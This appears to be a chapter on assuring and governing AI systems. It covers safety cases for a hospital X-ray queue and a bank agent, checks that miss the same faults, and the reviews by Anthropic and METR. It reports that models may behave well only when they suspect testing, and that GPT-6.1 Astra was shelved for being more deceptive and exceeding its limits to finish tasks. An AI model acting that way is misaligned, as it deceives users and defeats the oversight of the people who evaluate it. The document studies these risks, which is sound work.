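A right to appeal helps only those who use it. Suppose a model wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal and 40 win. The agency can report that four out of five appeals succeed, but 960 people still lack money they are owed. Some may not have understood the refusal letter, and others may have been too ill, busy or frightened to respond. New York's hiring law attracted two complaints in two years, according to the vendor blog *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, and applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain.

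An agency should publish how many decisions it makes, how many people appeal, how long appeals take and how many succeed. It should also recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged. When several successful appeals have the same cause, the agency should correct every similar case without waiting for more people to complain. It should also stop collecting a disputed debt until the dispute is over. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended this, except where the law expressly allows collection to continue.

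Even a rarely used appeal can protect many people if the result is public and applies beyond one case, as it did after Deanna Amato challenged Robodebt in the Federal Court.

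## Combining the evidence into a decision

The hospital that wants to reorder its chest X-rays needs several kinds of evidence. It can combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer starts with the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The writer should also record why each piece of evidence might be wrong.

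### A safety case for the X-ray queue

"The AI is safe" is too vague for anyone to support or refute. A better top claim is that using version 4.0 of the software to reorder chest X-rays from family doctors at this hospital puts patients at no more risk than reading the X-rays in order of arrival. That could depend on six smaller claims:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
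| No scan leaves the queue before a radiologist reports on it | Proof about the queue software | The compiler, the hardware or the link to the records system could fail |
| No scan waits more than five days | Proof about the order of the queue, and monitoring of real waits | There may be too few radiologists |
| Patients with lung cancer do not wait longer for a diagnosis | The LungIMPACT trial | Other hospitals, and an uncertain result |
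| The software works on this hospital's patients and machines | A test on old local scans with known diagnoses | Few of those scans show cancer |
| Staff would notice a decline and switch the software off | A monitoring plan and a practice run | Confirmed cancers arrive slowly |
| The use is lawful, and someone answers for mistakes | Review by lawyers and the hospital's safety board | Staff may not follow the written policy |

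Proof alone cannot establish the second sub-claim. The engineers could add a rule that any scan that has waited three days goes ahead of all newer ones, and prove that the code follows it, but the waits could still grow. If 200 scans arrive each day and the radiologists report on 180, the backlog after 50 days is 1,000 scans, which is more than five days' work in any order. The hospital has to monitor the waits and find more radiologists if the waits grow.

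Whether the trial supports the third sub-claim depends on how much delay the hospital would accept. The LungIMPACT results are compatible with diagnosis taking up to 16% longer with prioritisation. If the hospital decided beforehand to tolerate any delay under 20%, the trial is sufficient, but if it set the limit at 10%, the hospital needs more evidence. The trial measured an average, which could hide longer waits for patients whose cancer the software missed.

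The top claim needs all six sub-claims, so it can't be more probable than the least certain one. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure of five of them but only 60% sure that its staff would notice a decline. More work on the proof might raise its confidence in the first sub-claim to 99.9%, but the chance that all six are true would still be at most 60%. Small doubts also add up, so if the hospital is 95% sure of each sub-claim, the chance that all six are true is about 74% if the doubts are unrelated, and it could be as low as 70%.

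A safety case can also leave out claims it needs. The table does not address whether radiologists will look less carefully at scans the software has not flagged. The hospital should therefore ask someone who did not write the case to look for missing claims.

### Checks that miss the same faults

How much a second check reduces doubt about a claim depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, the second catches 90% of the faults that got past the first, so only 1% of all faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% get past both and the second check adds nothing.

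Real pairs of checks often fall between missing faults independently and missing exactly the same ones. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of all faults, and a shared assumption hides 5% of all faults from both. Each check must then miss about 5.3% of the remaining faults. Even if those other misses are independent, about 5.3% of all faults get past both checks, roughly five times the 1% expected if all their misses were independent. A third check with the same assumption and miss rate would lower this only to about 5.0%, and no number of such checks could bring it below 5%.

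The hospital could easily make this mistake. If it tests the software against old radiology reports and then monitors it against new ones, it treats the radiologists' readings as correct both times. When the software and the radiologist miss the same cancer, neither check records an error. Comparing the software's output with the patients' diagnoses a year later would reveal some of these cases.

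A check from outside the project is less likely to depend on the project's assumptions. The faulty encoder in Philipp's encryption software passed every proof but failed a test against published answers. OpenAI's checks on the sycophantic GPT-4o update were less independent, because user ratings influenced both the training and the A/B test.

An organisation can estimate how often two checks miss the same faults by planting faults and running both checks. If it plants 200 faults and each check misses 20, independent checks would both miss about two of the same faults. If both miss 12 of the same ones, the second check catches only 8 of the 20 faults the first missed, rather than about 18. The real overlap may be even larger, since people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

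### Release, wait or refuse

Even a good safety case is not enough to decide whether to deploy a system. The decision also depends on whether the system is useful, whether it would be better than the process it would replace despite its risks, how easily the organisation could undo any harm, and what it could learn by waiting.

Suppose the bank thinks there is an 80% chance that its payment agent is good. A good agent would save €10,000 a month for two years, and a bad one would lose €20,000 a month until the bank stopped it. The bank could release the agent now or spend six months testing it on past payments. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the test is free and always right.

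Let *p* be the chance that the agent is good and *H* the harm a bad agent would do before the bank stopped it. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a good agent now and *B*′ the smaller benefit of releasing it after the test. Waiting is better if:

(1 − *p*) × *H* > *p* × (*B* − *B*′)

The left side is the expected harm that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected benefit that waiting gives up. If the agent is good, waiting six months gives up €60,000 of savings, so the right side is 0.8 × €60,000, or €48,000. If the bank would notice a bad agent within six months, *H* is €120,000 and the left side is €24,000, so the bank should release the agent now. If the bank would not notice for the full two years, *H* is €480,000 and the left side is €96,000, so it should wait.

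The bank could also release the agent to a random 10% of customers for six months and compare them with the rest. If that comparison also gives the right answer, the expected values are:

| Choice | If the bank would notice a bad agent in six months | If it would not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | €168,000 | €96,000 |
| Test for six months first | €144,000 | €144,000 |
| Release to 10% for six months first | €146,400 | €146,400 |

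The agent and the bank's opinion of it are the same in both columns. Only the bank's ability to notice and stop the harm differs, and that changes the best choice.

If the bank would not otherwise notice a bad agent, a six-month test is worth the delay only if it catches more than a third of bad agents. A test that bad agents usually recognise might catch too few. In that case, the bank should look for a better test, or refuse to deploy the agent if the remaining risk is too high.

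This rule is seriously limited because it adds up benefits and harms without accounting for who receives them. A city could use it to justify unlawfully taking rent support from a few tenants because everyone else saved money. Legal rights have to come first, and the calculation can then compare the lawful options.

The rule also works poorly for very rare disasters. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing €1 trillion has an expected cost of €10 million, while a 1 in 10 million chance has an expected cost of €100,000. Testing can rarely distinguish between such small probabilities, so the decision depends on a guess. For these risks it seems better to set a maximum acceptable risk in advance and require convincing evidence that the system's risk is below it.

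The hospital's decision is easier. If its patients wait 53 days for a CT scan, as in LungIMPACT, getting the X-ray report 13 hours sooner will probably not help them much. The likely harm is also small, and staff can switch the software off quickly, but the hospital would do better to spend the money on CT appointments. A hospital that already has spare CT appointments could reasonably turn prioritisation on for randomly chosen days and measure the result.

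Some hospitals might prefer to use the software as a second reader, since it flagged 53 cancers that radiologists had missed. That use would need its own safety case, including evidence about how many healthy patients would have extra scans.

### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose a simpler test of whether a use of AI is ready for approval, which they call Verification Coverage. An assessor answers six yes-or-no questions about one particular deployment:

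- Does real use stay within the purpose that someone has authorised?
- Can anyone check the outputs, by a formal, empirical or institutional method?
- Would monitoring detect failures and changes after release?
- Is a named person or organisation responsible?
- Can affected people obtain reasons and appeal?
- Has the organisation decided in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the system, and who would do so?

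Each yes scores 1 and each no scores 0, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A single no therefore blocks the deployment until the organisation fixes the problem and someone assesses it again. Six yeses allow the deployment to be considered but do not require anyone to approve it. If the scores were averaged, a system that failed only because it had no way to appeal would still score 0.83 instead of 0.

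Konrad and colleagues also use the six components to compare existing rules in five areas, mostly in the United States:

| Area | Authorised use | Checkable outputs | Monitoring | Responsibility | Appeal | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Hiring | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
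| Driving and critical infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

"High" means that law, binding procedure or routine practice provides the component. "Medium" means that the component is partial, voluntary or unevenly enforced, and "low" means that it is minimal or hard to use in practice. The ratings show gaps in both lending and driverless cars. A refused borrower has a right to reasons, but the public usually can't tell whether the lender's model is getting worse. Driverless car companies have to report crashes, but pedestrians have little chance to object to the cars.

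Every area has at least one "low", so if "low" counted as a no, the rule would block AI in all five, including every AI medical device the FDA has authorised. Konrad and colleagues avoid this conclusion by presenting the table as an assessment of the surrounding rules, not of any product. A hospital could still get a yes for monitoring by doing its own monitoring.

But they don't explain whether "medium" should count as a yes or a no. Credit fails on one component if "medium" counts as a yes and on three if it counts as a no. Some of the ratings are also debatable. Hiring gets a "medium" for appeals, although Konrad and colleagues write that New York City's law gives a rejected applicant no meaningful way to appeal.

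They consider the objection that the scores will create false precision, and reply that assessors should always publish all six answers, so that a single number can't hide the weakest, and that nobody can raise the score by improving a component that is already strong. This answers the worry about averages, but a yes-or-no score can still hide large differences in quality. A hospital that checks its software against 50 confirmed cancers is much more likely to overlook a decline than one that uses 100, but both have a monitoring plan, so both could get a yes.

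An organisation can also raise a crude score through paperwork alone. It could write a rule for withdrawing its system and then ignore it, much as an employer can publish a bias audit and keep using the tool. Assessors could make this harder by requiring a measurable result for each yes. For example, monitoring might pass only if it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a doubled error rate within three months, and an appeal process only if successful appeals led to corrections within a stated time. Assessors would still disagree about where to set these limits, but others could see and debate them.

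Some uses may have no available check. Konrad and colleagues accept that their rule would block these uses, but suggest that AI could still advise a named person who makes the decision. This works if the person has another way to judge the case, as a doctor does when she can order a scan. If nobody can tell whether the output is right, naming a decision-maker does not create a check, and officials often defer to the machine anyway.

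Blocking the AI can also leave in place a human process that nobody has checked. Amsterdam's caseworkers showed bias too when the city tested them. The six questions would be more useful if assessors also asked them about the existing process, so that an organisation could not just assume it was safe.

### Safety cases for frontier models

The six questions suit a hospital, which uses one product for one purpose. The developer of a frontier model has to make the release decision before anyone knows most of the model's uses. The model could also do serious harm while only the developer's staff have access to it.

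*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three kinds of argument that developers typically make in safety cases for such models. An inability argument is that the model lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had those skills. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

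Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) has eight main claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

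The claim about unnoticed misalignment shows why dependence between arguments matters. Anthropic uses four weaker arguments to support its conclusion that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Two of them, from experience with earlier models and from an assessment of the current ones, each support only "unlikely". The other two, about how training could produce misalignment, support only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail together. Experience with earlier models probably comes partly from tests similar to those used on the current ones, so a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could undermine more than one of the arguments. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

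Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. Claude might find errors that people missed, but it is not an independent check on an argument about whether Claude models can be trusted.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks as a result. A control argument needs evidence both that the safeguards work and that they are running.

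### METR's reviews

METR, which ran the trials with software developers, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

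Of the three arguments, METR accepted the one about inability and doubted the other two. The inability argument is a reasonable basis for tolerating the July models, but it weakens as models become more capable. METR's agreement may not cover newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

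METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how the company's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research.

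Some of that evidence appeared only after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. It supports the belief that the model was safe, but Anthropic could not have used it in the release decision. A developer that keeps releasing models on weak evidence may be right several times and then be wrong about a model that does more damage.

In November, METR examined the same kind of risk for Anthropic's July models, this time with much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Setting a threshold in advance is good practice, but it protects people only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it.

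### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Published safety cases usually end in a decision to release, but in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the model had fallen short on safety.

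In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) relays the explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessors and more prone to exceed its limits to finish a task. The two faults are worse together, because a model that oversteps its instructions and then hides it is harder to catch.

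The decision makes sense under the rule for waiting. If the tests were wrong, OpenAI lost some revenue and its customers waited longer for a better model, but if they were right, a release could have exposed a very large number of people to an agent that deceived them. The tests may have made the model look worse than it is, but a delay was justified even without proof that the model was dangerous. By December, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's public tests, which is encouraging, although those tests do not cover every kind of deception.

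Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not make this decision. OpenAI could have released the model, and a competitor with similar results might do so.

Published policies give outsiders little basis for predicting such choices. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most policies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and they often left unclear who could veto a release.

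Those scores measure what the policies promised in 2025, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. The scores are low partly because the standard is high for AI companies, which have had much less time than airlines to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so inexperience does not explain the whole shortfall.

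### Who checks the developers

One proposal is to give the job to independent verification organisations, which are licensed groups of experts who assess whether an AI system meets stated requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, describes how quickly American states are adopting versions of this idea:

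- Connecticut created a pilot programme in May 2026 that can select up to five such organisations.
- Illinois passed a law in July that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028.
- California created an official designation for verification organisations in September, but did not require any developer to hire one.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months.

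Of the three state laws, Illinois's has the strongest requirement because a developer can't decline the audit. But developers can release new versions between annual audits. METR published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 in November. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a new version needs a new review, so an annual audit should at least examine how the developer makes decisions about versions released between audits.

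They also object that most of these laws concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A hospital or an employer could still misuse a model that had passed such an audit. They want verification to cover particular uses too, but only where the risk justifies it. For example, using a model to screen job applicants might need an outside review, while using the same model to draft emails would not.

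Auditors need enough access to test the claims they are asked to judge. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* compares the access that laws seem to depend on with the access that independent evaluators normally get. Verifying claims about catastrophic capabilities under California's SB 53 may require evidence from close to the model's internals, but evaluators usually see only its behaviour and documents. An audit law would leave this gap in place unless it required deeper access.

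The access that AI developers voluntarily give outside evaluators varies widely. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days with the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could also edit the summary. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, as well as company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

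Giving an evaluator more access does not always give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR describes as open to several interpretations.

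*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders should not have to do this. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies. This seems right while there are no agreed methods for measuring the risk. Where some evidence is too sensitive to publish, a regulator could see all of the evidence and decide what to release, as already happens with trade secrets in European credit scoring.

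A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as an employer that does so under New York City's hiring law. METR's agreement for Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, which avoids that conflict, but METR still depended on Anthropic's willingness to give it access. Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the organisation that pays from the one that evaluates, and discuss how a common fund could collect and distribute the money. The fund's managers would also need protection from industry influence, since whoever chooses the auditors could favour lenient ones.

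Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. He also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors with similar ties might have to step aside.

The objection that METR lacks authority is correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and METR cannot stop a release. The objection that METR lacks independence is weaker, because METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence. Its reviews are useful to anyone deciding how far to trust the company.
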